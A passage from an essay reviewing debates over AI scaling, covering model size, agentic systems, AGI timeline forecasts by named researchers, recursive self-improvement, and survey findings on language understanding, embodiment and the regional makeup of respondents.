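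Download counts give some support to the case for smaller models. Lohn found that the 7B version of Meta's first Llama model had 25 times as many downloads as the 65B version, probably because it is cheaper and runs on a single chip. But if researchers stopped building large models, they would have no better ones to distill into small ones.

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling works but argues that its shrinking returns are a bottleneck, which developers can best overcome with agentic systems. It cites the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann and their colleagues as evidence for the bottleneck. Those laws concern loss, so they can't show whether agentic systems would do better. Such systems also benefit from stronger models.

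In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, abandoned his view that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mostly for reasons other than parameter counts, including how fast AI went from failing school contests to solving famous open problems. Patel argues that AI research is similar to the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can quickly check whether a new method lowers the loss or raises a score.

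Proponents of recursive self-improvement expect AI systems to find better training methods and data, which would speed up progress. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment comparing training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and machine-written text. If that is right, some of the improvement from old to new models that looks like an effect of scale came from better data.

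In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two guests disagree about how soon AI will surpass every human expert. Ege Erdil, who estimated the sizes of closed models for Epoch AI in 2024 and is now at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that this will happen before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software could produce many orders of magnitude of progress with fixed compute and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Kokotajlo expects limits such as models' need for huge amounts of data to fade once AI does the research.

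The forecaster with the later date is therefore the one who thinks progress depends more on compute and data. The length of a timeline doesn't necessarily show how much a forecaster expects from scale, so surveys about AGI can't be used to decide whether a 400B model is worth building instead of a 70B one. None of the surveys above included a question about diminishing returns in the sense used in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, which is results worse than the fitted laws predict.

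### Questions about understanding and culture

Surveys have included very few questions about social or cultural understanding. The closest ones in the 2022 survey were about language. In that survey, 51% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and compute, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 67% agreed for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure such understanding. A large majority wanted the field to draw more on disciplines such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, which suggests they thought something besides size was missing.

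AAAI's report takes a stronger position on common sense. Its chapter on AI with a physical body argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people assume they share, and that an agent can learn it only by interacting with the world. Three quarters of respondents to the chapter's questions thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but they had chosen the topic themselves, so they probably favored it more than their colleagues did.

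Patel expects methods developed on checkable tasks to carry over to other abilities, just as the transformer, which researchers first built for translation, became the architecture behind today's language models. The evidence so far is less encouraging for social understanding, since training models to reason has done little to improve their performance on humor or on predicting how people answer surveys.

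None of these surveys asked whether larger models would narrow the gaps between cultures, and their respondents would have been a poor sample for that question. In the 2022 survey, 58% of respondents were from the United States, 3% from China and 1% from India. Views also varied by region, with 61% of American respondents but only 31% of European ones thinking a text-only model could understand language. In AAAI's survey, about 8% of respondents were from outside North America, Asia and Europe.
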